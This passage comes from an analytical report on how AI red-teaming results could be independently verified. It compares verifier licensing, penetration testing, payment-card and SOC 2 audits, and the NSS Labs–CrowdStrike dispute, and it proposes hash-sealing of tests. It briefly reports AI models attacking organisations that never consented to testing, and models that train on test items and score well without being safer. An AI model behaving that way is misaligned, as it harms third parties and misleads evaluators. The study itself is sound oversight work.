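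Licensing could also make each verifier stricter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give it a reason to resist pressure from clients, but also to list every conceivable fault in case one mattered later. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent, because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

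The same threat did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. The FRONTIER Act also allows re-checks, which Gujarat introduced only in its improved system. It does not adopt random assignment or payment from a central pool, so the laboratory would still choose its verifier.

Opponents of licensing worry about cost. Industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data that developers would have to share, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Supporters answer, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the spending thresholds exempt smaller companies. This addresses the cost to small laboratories, but small testing firms would still need approved methods and reporting systems before earning their first fee.

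A strict rule on independence could exclude the most experienced testers. The under secretary would have to find that each verifier was independent of the AI industry. That would be hard to establish for Irregular and Gray Swan, and perhaps even for METR, whose staff have social ties to the laboratories. A large consultancy might qualify more easily, but it would probably need to subcontract the attacks, and the same conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its subcontractors. If the regulations were loose enough to admit these vendors, the independence requirement would mean little.

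A small licensed group could also become too important to punish. If only three organisations held licences and one did poor work, revoking its licence would leave its clients without a verifier and the other two with more work than they could handle. The laboratories and the organisations would all know this. All three organisations might also use the same specialist's test environment, so a single fault could affect every assessment in the country.

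The bill's sponsors evidently expected a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the first verifier with room for a client was licensed, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number and independence of verifiers, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law because verifiers can then change their methods as models change. However, the under secretary would have to approve every element of a verifier's plan, which could slow the adoption of new attacks.

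Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a single standards organisation that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Independent technical experts would review models for it (Claims Journal, 2026). With only one tester, laboratories could not shop around for a lenient one, and shared funding would resemble Gujarat's central pool. But the plan would concentrate the risk of capture, because the industry would pay for the only organisation whose reviews counted. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, whose models the organisation would review, both praised the idea.

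The case for licensing is strongest where the tests stay secret. If verifiers had to publish the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the grader's error rate, other specialists could often spot a lenient one, and a licence would matter less. Neither bill requires verifiers to publish all this. The FRONTIER Act requires a description of the methods, but the under secretary would decide in later regulations how detailed it must be, and the developer could redact trade secrets from the public copy.

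## Penetration testing and compliance audits

Computer security has had approved assessors and test reports that the public can't read in full for decades, and the FRONTIER Act would bring both to AI. In a penetration test, a company pays a firm to try to break into its systems to find out whether criminals could. The company's customers and banks seldom see the firm's report, so they often rely on auditors who check the company's security in general.

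### How a penetration test works

Suppose a payroll company wants a test of the website where its clients' employees look up their payslips. The company and the tester first agree on a written scope, which lists the web addresses to attack, the dates, the accounts the tester will get, and whether the tester may try anything that could crash the site. SP 800-115, a guide to security testing from the American standards agency NIST, includes a template for these "rules of engagement" (NIST, 2008).

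Someone with authority over the website then gives the tester signed permission. Without it, the test would be a crime in most countries. The payroll company can't authorise an attack on somebody else's systems, so the scope has to be exact. In the Irregular incidents, models attacked organisations that had never agreed to a test.

NIST's guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the tester lists the machines and programs within the scope and looks for versions with known flaws. A successful attack often exposes more of the network, so the tester then returns to discovery. For example, a tester logged in to a payroll site as an ordinary employee might notice that the address of the payslip page ends in 1041, change the number to 1042 and see a colleague's salary.

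The report describes the flaw, rates its severity, lists the steps to reproduce it with screenshots, and recommends a fix. One of the company's engineers can follow the steps and see the same payslip within a minute. The engineer then changes the site to check who is asking, and the tester tries 1042 again. Many contracts include this retest in the price.

Each finding in a penetration test report is reproducible, but the report as a whole is not, because it also implies that the tester found nothing else in the week available, and a second tester might have found something else within hours.

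The company keeps the report private because a reader could use it to steal payslips until the repair is finished. Even after that, the report describes the inside of the company's network. Secrecy does little harm at this stage because the engineers who must act on the findings have all of them. It matters more when the payroll company wants to reassure its clients, typically by showing them a short letter stating that a named firm tested the site on certain dates and that the company has repaired the serious faults. This leaves the clients in much the same position as readers of a system card.

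### What accreditation and public records add

CREST, a non-profit membership body that began in Britain, accredits penetration-testing firms after examining their methods, how they protect clients' data and how they handle complaints. It also sets exams for individual testers. Some buyers require CREST accreditation, as does the Bank of England for its programme of simulated attacks on banks. Accreditation keeps out firms with no procedures or untrained staff and gives unhappy clients somewhere to complain. But CREST doesn't repeat the tests, so accreditation is weak evidence about any particular report. No accreditation for AI red-teamers has comparable standing.

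The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns a number to each publicly known flaw in widely used software. Log4Shell, one of the flaws that Trajectory Labs used in its test of Fable, is CVE-2021-44228. A separate system rates severity from 0 to 10 using the answers to standard questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and Log4Shell scored 10.

If two testers both report CVE-2021-44228, known as Log4Shell, their client knows that they found the same flaw and can look up which versions have it and how to repair them. The first repair was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2021-45046, which let administrators tell a partly repaired system from a repaired one.

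The payslip flaw would probably never get a CVE number, because it exists on only one company's website. The company would have to rely on the tester's description of the flaw and opinion of how serious it was. Many penetration test findings are like this, so CVE makes only some of testers' results comparable.

### Do two testers find the same flaws?

There is little published evidence on how much competent penetration testers disagree, and no well-established figure. Testing firms rarely release their reports, and few customers pay several firms to attack the same system separately and then publish what each one found.

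The number of undiscovered flaws would be easy to estimate. Suppose two firms test the payroll site independently. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds ten, with six on both lists, so the company now knows of 16. The second firm found half of the flaws the first firm found. If it also found about half of all the flaws on the site, there are about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), and four are still unknown. The real number is probably higher, because both firms tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

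A laboratory with two red-teaming vendors could do the same calculation, but it would first have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same one. The match is obvious when two findings both concern payslip 1042, but not when two cover stories both involve a worried chemistry teacher.

Auditors' disagreements are slightly better documented, because a breach or a leak sometimes gives outsiders a reason to go through the work again.

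### Payment cards and the Heartland breach

Businesses that handle card payments must follow a public standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its many requirements include a penetration test at least once a year and a retest after repairs. Smaller merchants can generally assess themselves with a questionnaire. Data Centre Solutions' *US banks take Trustwave and Target to court* explains that independent businesses called Qualified Security Assessors check large merchants. The card industry's council approves these assessors, but the company being assessed chooses and pays its own, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors.

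According to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*, the American payment processor Heartland Payment Systems hired Trustwave in 2005 for yearly compliance checks and later added monthly scans, penetration tests and other services. Trustwave was thus partly assessing defences it had tested itself, and an assessor in that position has a reason not to look for faults that its own testers missed.

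In June 2018, two insurers that had paid out about $30 million over a data breach at Heartland, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave in Illinois for professional malpractice, as Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports. According to the lawsuit, which InfoWatch's *Security firm sued for breach detection failure* describes, attackers got into Heartland's systems on 24 July 2007 by SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through a web page, and installed malicious software on its servers on 14 May 2008. The insurers alleged that Trustwave missed both events and still certified Heartland as compliant. They also alleged that Visa reviewed Heartland's servers after the breach and concluded that the certification was wrong.

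Trustwave denied liability. In a statement in MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit*, it called the claim "time-barred and unwarranted" and argued that, under the contract, an assessment of compliance was no guarantee against a breach. It had already filed a suit of its own in Delaware. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* gives the opposite order, with Trustwave suing second, but Dark Reading's account agrees with Trustwave's.)

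Trustwave's argument about guarantees is sound, because a company can meet every requirement on the day of the assessment and install something insecure a week later, and a clever attacker may breach a company that meets them all. But the insurers also made the narrower claim that Heartland did not meet the requirements when Trustwave certified it. A public standard makes it possible to settle that claim, because a second assessor can check the company's records against the same requirements. According to the complaint, Visa did something similar.

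Even if the complaint describes Visa's review correctly, it is weak evidence of how often assessors are wrong in general, because Visa's reviewers knew that a breach had happened and presumably where to look, while Trustwave's assessors did not. Data Centre Solutions mentions several serious breaches at certified companies, which led people to question the checks. These breaches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if nearly all large merchants are certified, nearly all those breached will be too, however good or bad the checks are. Testing whether certification helps would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without certificates.

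The insurers sued about ten years after the breach. A red-teaming vendor whose only worry was a lawsuit like this could test dozens of AI models before a court examined its work on the first.

### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

A company that stores other businesses' data will often show them a SOC 2 report, which gives an accountant's opinion on the company's security measures, known as controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. State law reserves the work for licensed accountants, and the report is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of a company's finances. It can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability,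 confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have had quite different examinations, and a customer has to read the reports to see what each one covered.

A Type I report covers how the controls are designed, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company describes its own systems and controls, and the accountant has to choose the tests, run them and write the conclusions.

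Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these examinations. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of writing the accountants' conclusions before any accountant had seen the evidence, and of using audit firms that signed whatever they received. The accuser and other customers worked from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices.

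The 259 Type II reports are more damaging. According to deepdelver, they all had identical tests and conclusions, even the same missing word. The same four controls "could not be tested" in every report because the events that would have triggered them had not happened. If the reports were accurate, none of the companies had reported a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer during the months under review.

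If a company has a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change in key staff, which is generous for a young firm, the chance that 259 companies would all do so is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. Even at 99% per company, the chance would be only about 7%.

Delve's software published a "trust page" showing customers the security measures of deepdelver's employer. According to deepdelver, the page included a penetration test that had never taken place. Delve had also offered a SOC 2 report, a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if the entire price had gone toward the test, it would have come to $30 an hour.

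Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims* and said that it does not issue reports. According to Delve, it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft to edit, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also said that the draft templates come from auditors, and that reports overlap because most companies adopt the same standard controls.

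This is a reasonable explanation for identical lists of controls, but a much weaker one for identical results, because auditors who had actually examined 259 companies should have found at least one that had lost a customer. deepdelver also compared the leaked files with final reports that customers such as the payment company Ziina had published, and reported finding no difference except the signature. That counts against another argument Delve could make, that the leaked files were only drafts and auditors corrected them later. Anyone with both versions can repeat the comparison, which makes it better evidence than deepdelver's claims about what Delve's staff knew or intended.

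One leaked report did include a detailed description of the client's security, apparently written by the client, Duos Edge. According to deepdelver, the report's tests and conclusions were still the same as every other client's, so much of the security Duos Edge described had gone untested.

Delve's tone changed within weeks, when its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and penetration tests, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik still denied the main accusations, blaming an attacker who he said had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and mixed "fabricated claims" with selected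 screenshots.

Whether someone stole the data and whether the reports were genuine are separate questions. Kaushik in effect confirmed that Delve's "audit tracking spreadsheet" was real when he complained that the attacker took it. He did not explain in the statement why the Type II reports had identical conclusions.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme, and that Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, and the allegations fit Delve's case. The notice announces no findings, and the accusations against Delve remain contested. In the notice, the AICPA warns that it will act against members who did not follow professional standards and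 will help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

The AICPA has also changed peer review, the system that requires firms doing this work to let other accountants inspect samples of it. In May 2026, the AICPA alerted reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the timetable looks too short or there are other warning signs, a reviewer may now compare about five files from different partners with each other and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, the work does not meet the standards. In some cases, an expert then re-examines the reviewer's conclusions.

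A boilerplate report can look normal by itself, so identifying one requires comparing it with the vendor's reports for other clients. Customers and critics of AI laboratories can't make that comparison. If a vendor gave four laboratories the same test with the same results, only the vendor would have all four reports.

### How AI red-teaming compares

| | Penetration test | Payment-card assessment | SOC 2 | Vendor's result in a system card |
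|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester judges against | The scope in the contract | A public standard | Public criteria, applied to the company's own controls | Whatever the vendor and the laboratory agreed |
| Who may do it | Anyone with permission, though some buyers require accreditation | An approved assessor, at large companies | A licensed accountant | Anyone the laboratory chooses |
| Who usually sees the full report | The customer | The company, its bank and the card companies | The company and customers who promise confidentiality | The laboratory |
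| Who can check the work | The customer | The council that approves assessors | Other accountants | The laboratory |

A repair is much easier to confirm in ordinary software than in a model, whose answers vary from one run to the next. The payroll site runs the same check every time, so if payslip 1042 stays hidden on the retest, the engineer can be fairly sure that this route is closed. Now suppose a jailbreak worked 20% of the time before the laboratory retrained the model. If the retraining did nothing, ten attempts would all fail about 11% of the time, and the vendor would need 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. For a jailbreak that worked 5% of the time, the vendor would need 59 failures in a row.

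Those attempts would show only that one wording had stopped working. An engineer can read the line of code that now protects the payslips and work out what else it blocks. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a model, so the vendor has to test other wordings. Retraining can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Software fixes can fail in both ways too, as the first fix for Log4Shell did, but programmers can usually find the cause.

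Jailbreaks seldom have an agreed name or severity score. One exception is an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that used hidden instructions to extract a company's data. It got the number CVE-2025-32711, partly because it was a flaw in a particular product that Microsoft could repair. A cover story that gets several laboratories' models to discuss explosives is harder to list by product and version. Anthropic has its own definition of a "critical" jailbreak, but other laboratories don't have to use it. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was, they had no accepted scale like the one for software flaws such as Log4Shell.

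The certificates also name the standard used. A card company that receives Heartland's certificate can look up the standard and learn that it requires yearly penetration tests, while a reader of the invented system card has nothing similar to look up for the 12%. An assessment against a named standard can still be careless or dishonest, but Heartland's insurers and Delve's accuser could compare the work with what the standard required.

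AI testing is more open in some respects. Anthropic publicly names Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs and METR in its system cards, so readers can look up who owns each tester, what else it sells and which other laboratories it works for. The payroll company's clients may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to learn who tested its website. Anthropic also publishes unfavorable results, such as the 9.26% success rate for attacks on Fable's coding agents, whereas banks don't publish the share of simulated attacks that succeeded.

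Outsiders can also replicate an AI test far more easily than a penetration test. Once a laboratory releases a model, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it, although the laboratory may close the account. A stranger who repeated the payslip attack on the real website to check the tester's finding would be breaking the law.

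## NSS Labs and CrowdStrike: a court dispute over a private test method

Antivirus software is more like an AI model in that a tester can buy a copy and attack it without breaking into anyone's systems. The maker may still object. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a testing firm in Texas, to stop it from publishing a poor result for CrowdStrike's product Falcon. A judge refused to block the report. Two years later NSS Labs withdrew the result and apologised.

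NSS Labs ran two kinds of test. In a private test, a maker paid NSS Labs to examine one product, and the results stayed confidential. In a public test, NSS Labs compared rival products and sold the report, for about $12,000 according to CrowdStrike. NSS Labs said it never charged makers to take part in public tests, but the chief executive of one maker, Malwarebytes, claimed that NSS Labs had asked for tens of thousands of dollars.

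### From a private test to a public one

CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in April 2016 and paid $150,000 for two private tests, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, complained that NSS Labs had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. While the companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs announced that it would also include CrowdStrike's Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part.

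NSS Labs did not accept the refusal. CRN's *NSS Labs fires back at CrowdStrike over endpoint security test* reports that its chief executive, Vikram Phatak, wrote that participation "is not at the vendor's discretion". NSS Labs tried to buy Falcon, but CrowdStrike blocked the purchase. NSS Labs then found another company willing to buy a copy and cooperate.

CrowdStrike accused NSS Labs of fraud in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware. It alleged that NSS Labs paid a consultant to find a client that would order a trial licence as if for its own use, then pass the login details to NSS Labs. When CrowdStrike noticed the account, it cut Falcon off from the company's servers, on which the product depends, and the test stopped partway.

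### What the judge decided

CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in the US District Court for the District of Delaware on 10 February, four days before NSS Labs was due to release its report at a large security conference. CrowdStrike asked for an order barring NSS Labs from using Falcon in any public test and from publishing anything about the company. The judge refused on 13 February in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*

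| CrowdStrike's claim | NSS Labs' answer | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| The private contract ruled out a public test, and NSS Labs never returned the software | It used nothing from the private tests | The contract barred only the use of confidential information, and there was no convincing evidence of that; money could make up for unreturned software |
| NSS Labs got Falcon through a customer whose licence forbade sharing it or doing "any competitive analysis" | It had never had to accept those terms | No evidence that NSS Labs knew of that contract; any breach was the customer's and was already over |
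| NSS Labs took trade secrets | It tested only how well Falcon stood up to attacks | The report disclosed no secrets |

To get an order before trial, CrowdStrike also had to show harm that nobody could repair later. The judge thought the company could rebut a wrong result in public. Delay would hurt NSS Labs more, because buyers lose interest in tests of old products, and a tester could not survive if any company that questioned its methods could block a report. The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard-form contracts that forbid customers from assessing a product's performance.

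The judge read the report to look for trade secrets but did not decide whether the score was right. The judge called the results "likely true and legitimately obtained data", but their accuracy and the legitimacy of how they were obtained both later came into doubt. In December 2018 another judge let CrowdStrike pursue its fraud claim. NSS Labs had argued that every statement on the purchase order was literally true, and the judge answered that a half-truth can mislead as much as a lie. At that stage the court had to assume that CrowdStrike's allegations were true, and the companies settled before the allegations were tested at trial.

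### The score and its retraction

NSS Labs tested 13 products. CRN's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report* (2017) lists the effectiveness score of CrowdStrike's Falcon as 73.2%, while SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) lists it as 74.17%. Only Malwarebytes scored lower, at 57.9%, and the other 11 products scored at least 89.5%. Falcon and Malwarebytes both got the lowest rating, "caution".

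Within days CrowdStrike objected that the test was incomplete and that NSS Labs had run it with all of Falcon's prevention features off. NSS Labs conceded that Falcon's rating might have been different if the test had finished. But it said in SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* that it had not scored the missing parts as zero, and that Falcon had already missed several attacks before the disconnection. This was a fair answer to the complaint about the missing parts but didn't address the settings, because a product with its defences off will miss attacks however long the test runs.

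In May 2019 the companies reached a confidential settlement. NSS Labs then said that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled" and that its test results were inaccurate and did not meet its standards for publication, as Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports.

SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that the correction and apology were part of the settlement. NSS Labs therefore had a reason to agree to them to end the lawsuits, which makes the admission weaker evidence than a voluntary one. But the admission is specific and matches what CrowdStrike had said more than two years earlier. It doesn't show that Falcon would have done well with the right settings, and CrowdStrike's refusal to take part may have made the mistake more likely. Malwarebytes, by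 contrast, had installed its own product for the test.

### The antitrust suit

By then NSS Labs had filed its own lawsuit, in September 2018, against three makers (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both makers and testers. It alleged that the makers had agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow AMTSO's new standard, and to use licence terms to prevent comparative tests. The standard requires testers to send makers a test plan in advance, and NSS Labs argued that this let makers prepare their products for the test.

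NSS Labs had some evidence of pressure. According to its complaint, a Symantec employee had told AMTSO's members by email that Symantec would not deal with testers who ignored the standard. AMTSO also conceded that makers outnumbered testers among its members. The US Department of Justice quoted that concession in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) and urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the partial antitrust protection given to balanced standards bodies.

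The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. According to the court's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the standard was voluntary, ESET had voted against it, and NSS Labs had not shown how competition in any defined market had suffered. According to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec, NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October and dropped the case in December, the day before its answer to the makers' latest objections was due. The case ended without a court deciding whether there had been a boycott.

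Both sides claimed to be satisfied. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

### What the testing standard requires

AMTSO adopted the first version of its testing standard in May 2018 and has revised it since. The *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to notify product makers at least five business days before a public test. The test plan must describe the method, the test environment, the scoring and, in general terms, the source of the malware samples. Testers don't have to reveal the samples themselves, so they disclose less by giving notice than NSS Labs suggested.

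A maker can then become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants may check how the tester set up their product and attach public comments to the result. In return, they must disclose any feature that interferes with accurate testing and any important difference between the product tested and the one customers get. Under the standard, results from a wrongly configured product are unfair unless the plan allowed for that configuration.

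The right to dispute a result is weaker. A tester must state in the plan whether it offers a dispute process, but it doesn't have to offer one, and it may charge for disputes or restrict them to paying clients. Makers can ask to be left out of a test, but the tester may refuse unless its plan promised an opt-out.

As a participant in a test under these rules, CrowdStrike could have looked at Falcon's settings before NSS Labs published anything. Makers that refuse to participate don't have this right, and many refuse. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight makers, two of which became participants.

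AMTSO's approval confirms that the tester followed the procedure, not that the results are accurate. Makers also had a large part in writing that procedure. Of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 text, ten worked for makers and two for testing firms.

### Suppressed results and wrong ones

The dispute can support two opposite lessons. One is that makers who can veto tests will use the veto to hide bad results. CrowdStrike forbade comparisons in its licence terms, cut off the test partway, and asked a court to ban any publication about the company. If CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes had been able to veto their products' scores, the lowest published score would have been 89.5%, and buyers would have thought every product in the report was fairly good.

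In its 2019 group test, NSS Labs withheld the names of products with low scores, a policy its new chief executive called "promote, not demote". There is no proof that the lawsuits caused the change, but CrowdStrike's was still in progress at the time.

A product's maker can also get a result removed without going to court. In a 2025 test by MRG Effitas, Trend Micro objected to which of its products was tested and asked to be left out of the final report. MRG Effitas agreed after the dispute period had ended, and AMTSO (2025) still confirmed that the test complied with its standard. The assessor's note doesn't include Trend Micro's score, so a reader can't tell whether the tester removed a mistake or a bad result.

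The other lesson is that a tester who keeps its work private can publish a wrong result that the maker can't correct. NSS Labs' own retraction is the best evidence. CrowdStrike rebutted the result in public, as the judge had suggested, but buyers had only its word against the tester's, and the correction took 27 months. The judge had reasoned that the public soon loses interest in old products, and this applies equally to late corrections.

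Malwarebytes complained instead that the "malware" collection included harmless programs made by Microsoft and by Malwarebytes itself. NSS Labs replied that it had mixed in harmless software on purpose. This is good practice if products lose points for blocking harmless programs, but a serious error if they lose points for letting them through. A list of the files showing which ones a product should block would have settled the question.

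The companies' opinions are little help in judging the test. Cylance accused testing firms of "pay-to-play" tactics, but two months later it praised the NSS Labs report after scoring 99.69%. CrowdStrike recommended two other testers, both of which had certified its Falcon product.

Both lessons hold, because CrowdStrike needed someone to check the settings and correct the record, and neither requires the power to veto. NSS Labs had a good reason to keep its attacks secret before the test, but that reason doesn't justify keeping the product's settings secret, or the evidence once the test is over.

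### The same conflicts in AI testing

A laboratory can write a ban like CrowdStrike's into its terms of service. The Consumer Review Fairness Act might void such a clause in the United States, but the judge cited it only as evidence of the public interest and did not strike down CrowdStrike's terms. The Act covers only standard-form contracts, so it would probably not help a vendor that negotiated its own contract with a laboratory. A vendor that used a customer's account to hide its identity could face a fraud claim like the one against NSS Labs.

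Even with legal protection, an uninvited tester needs continued access to the model. CrowdStrike ended the test by disconnecting one account, and an AI developer can likewise cut off anyone who uses its model through an API. Cisco did not face this risk when it tested DeepSeek's R1, because anyone could download the model.

The retraction is a good argument for letting laboratories see a report before publication. AI tests can also be run with the wrong settings. Gray Swan found that Claude had been able to think in runs labelled "without thinking". A laboratory's engineers are well placed to notice that a vendor has tested the wrong version or left a filter off. But they can point out such errors without the power to edit the report or a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review of 20 October 2026.

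In a system card the roles are reversed, because the tested company publishes the result and readers may never see the tester's reply, as with Trajectory Labs' 11 "candidate breaks". AMTSO gives product makers the right to attach a public comment, but in this case a similar right would be more useful to the red-teaming vendor.

A laboratory is in CrowdStrike's position when a vendor it never hired tests its model. Suppose the vendor reports that the model gave dangerous answers to 60% of the vendor's private prompts, but tested it without the filters that customers get. The laboratory may suspect this but be unable to prove it. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has a way to report errors, but a laboratory that can't see the test items can't check whether the grader marked them correctly.

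AMTSO advises testers to use only samples that they can either give to product makers for checking or support with adequate evidence. In AI testing, sharing attacks carries a risk, because laboratories can train against the ones they receive. Disclosing the exact model version, settings and active filters carries little of that risk and would have been enough to expose a mistake like the one with Falcon.

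Speed also matters, because a correction to an AI test that took as long as CrowdStrike's would probably come when few people still used the model. AMTSO's standard gives testers and participants five business days to answer each other's questions.

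## Ways to check a test without publishing it

Like NSS Labs, AI vendors have good reasons for secrecy, but each reason covers only some of the details a second team needs.

### What the reasons for secrecy justify

The commercial argument for keeping attacks and test environments private is that they cost much more to build than to copy. If a vendor published them, a competitor could sell the same test for less, and vendors would have little reason to invest in new tests.

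The argument against publishing a dangerous test is that a working attack, or the model's answer to it, can give people help with serious harm that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If a vendor published either one, some of those people would find it, and the damage they could do would outweigh the benefit of letting more people check the test.

The third argument against publishing a test is that developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so the test will probably end up in the training data. A model trained on the test can score well without being any safer, so the vendor would have to write a new test.

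The table applies each argument to the seven details. "Yes" means that the argument justifies withholding the detail from the public.

| Detail | Trade secrets | Danger | Training on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No | No | No |
| Safeguards switched on | No | How they work, but not whether they were on | No |
| Attack material | Yes | Yes, while it works and adds to what is already public | Yes, while the test is in use |
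| Number of attempts | No | No | No |
| Test environment | The code and scenario, but not the basic settings | Any unrepaired flaw in real software | The scenario |
| Grader | Perhaps its instructions, but not its error rate | Any dangerous sample answers | Detailed marking rules, but not its error rate |
| Rule for choosing results | No | No | No |

A vendor can usually safely publish the number of attempts and the grader's measured error rate. A laboratory may not want to identify the exact model version, because that could hint at how it built the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it but reveals nothing else about it.

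Gray Swan and Promptfoo both published much of their work and still prospered, which counts against the commercial argument for secrecy. A vendor like Irregular can answer that Gray Swan held back the attacks, whereas Irregular's environments are its product. That is a fair reason not to publish the environments, but it doesn't justify refusing to show them to one outside checker who has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

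Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a jailbreak that a vendor reports only to its client may work on other models whose developers never hear of it. If its contract allows, the vendor could warn those developers privately, which would protect users without informing criminals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends publicly describing how the tester built and checked a dangerous dataset, possibly with invented examples.

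A bigger weakness in the argument about training is that the laboratory can usually see the test anyway. A vendor that uses the laboratory's API sends every attack to the laboratory's computers. Secrecy then keeps the test from everyone except the company with the most to gain from training on it. Vendors can forbid such training by contract, as SecureBio does, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify a laboratory's promise not to keep the data.

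### Showing the files to someone else

The most direct check is to have a second tester repeat a sample of the attacks on the vendor's machines, so that no files leave. The laboratory keeps the tested version of the model available for this. The second tester scores the model's answers before seeing the vendor's scores. It then publishes whether its attack success rate agrees with the vendor's, along with any faults it found, but none of the attacks.

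A check by a second team would have caught the unrecorded rule of thumb that changed the hypothetical vendor's figure from 12% to 20%. It might not have caught Irregular's open internet connection, because the second team would have used the same connection. The vendor also has to show its methods to a possible competitor, and somebody has to pay for the extra work. No large vendor is known to have published the result of such a check.

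Government institutes have come closer to reproducing each other's tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of these institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. A report that names ten institutes therefore doesn't show that all ten reproduced the test. The EU's AI Office came closer to being a second tester, because it ran tests that others had designed.

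A vendor can instead give its complete methods to a government institute or another trusted body before it reports a result. That body records the date, checks that the files are complete and can rerun the test if someone disputes the result. Gray Swan did part of this when it gave its contest data to AISI and CAISI. In a new programme, the American standards agency NIST holds the test data itself. Developers submit models, and NIST supplies the datasets and scoring methods while keeping the data out of training, according to CDO Magazine.

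Depositing test files achieves little if nobody has the staff to examine them. A body that holds several vendors' red-team attacks also becomes a target for hackers. METR (2026) described that year's attacks on its own systems as near misses.

### Sealing a test before the run

A vendor can prove that it didn't change a test after seeing the results, without showing the test to anyone beforehand. It puts the test items, marking rules and reporting rule into a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string before the run. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, and the random number stops people from checking guesses about the contents. Afterwards the vendor shows the file to a checker, who runs the same program and will get the same string only if the file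 is unchanged.

The vendor can also seal each item separately, so the checker needs to see only a few. Suppose a test has 500 prompts and the vendor replaced 50 of them after the run. A checker who opens 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one replacement, and the other 470 stay secret.

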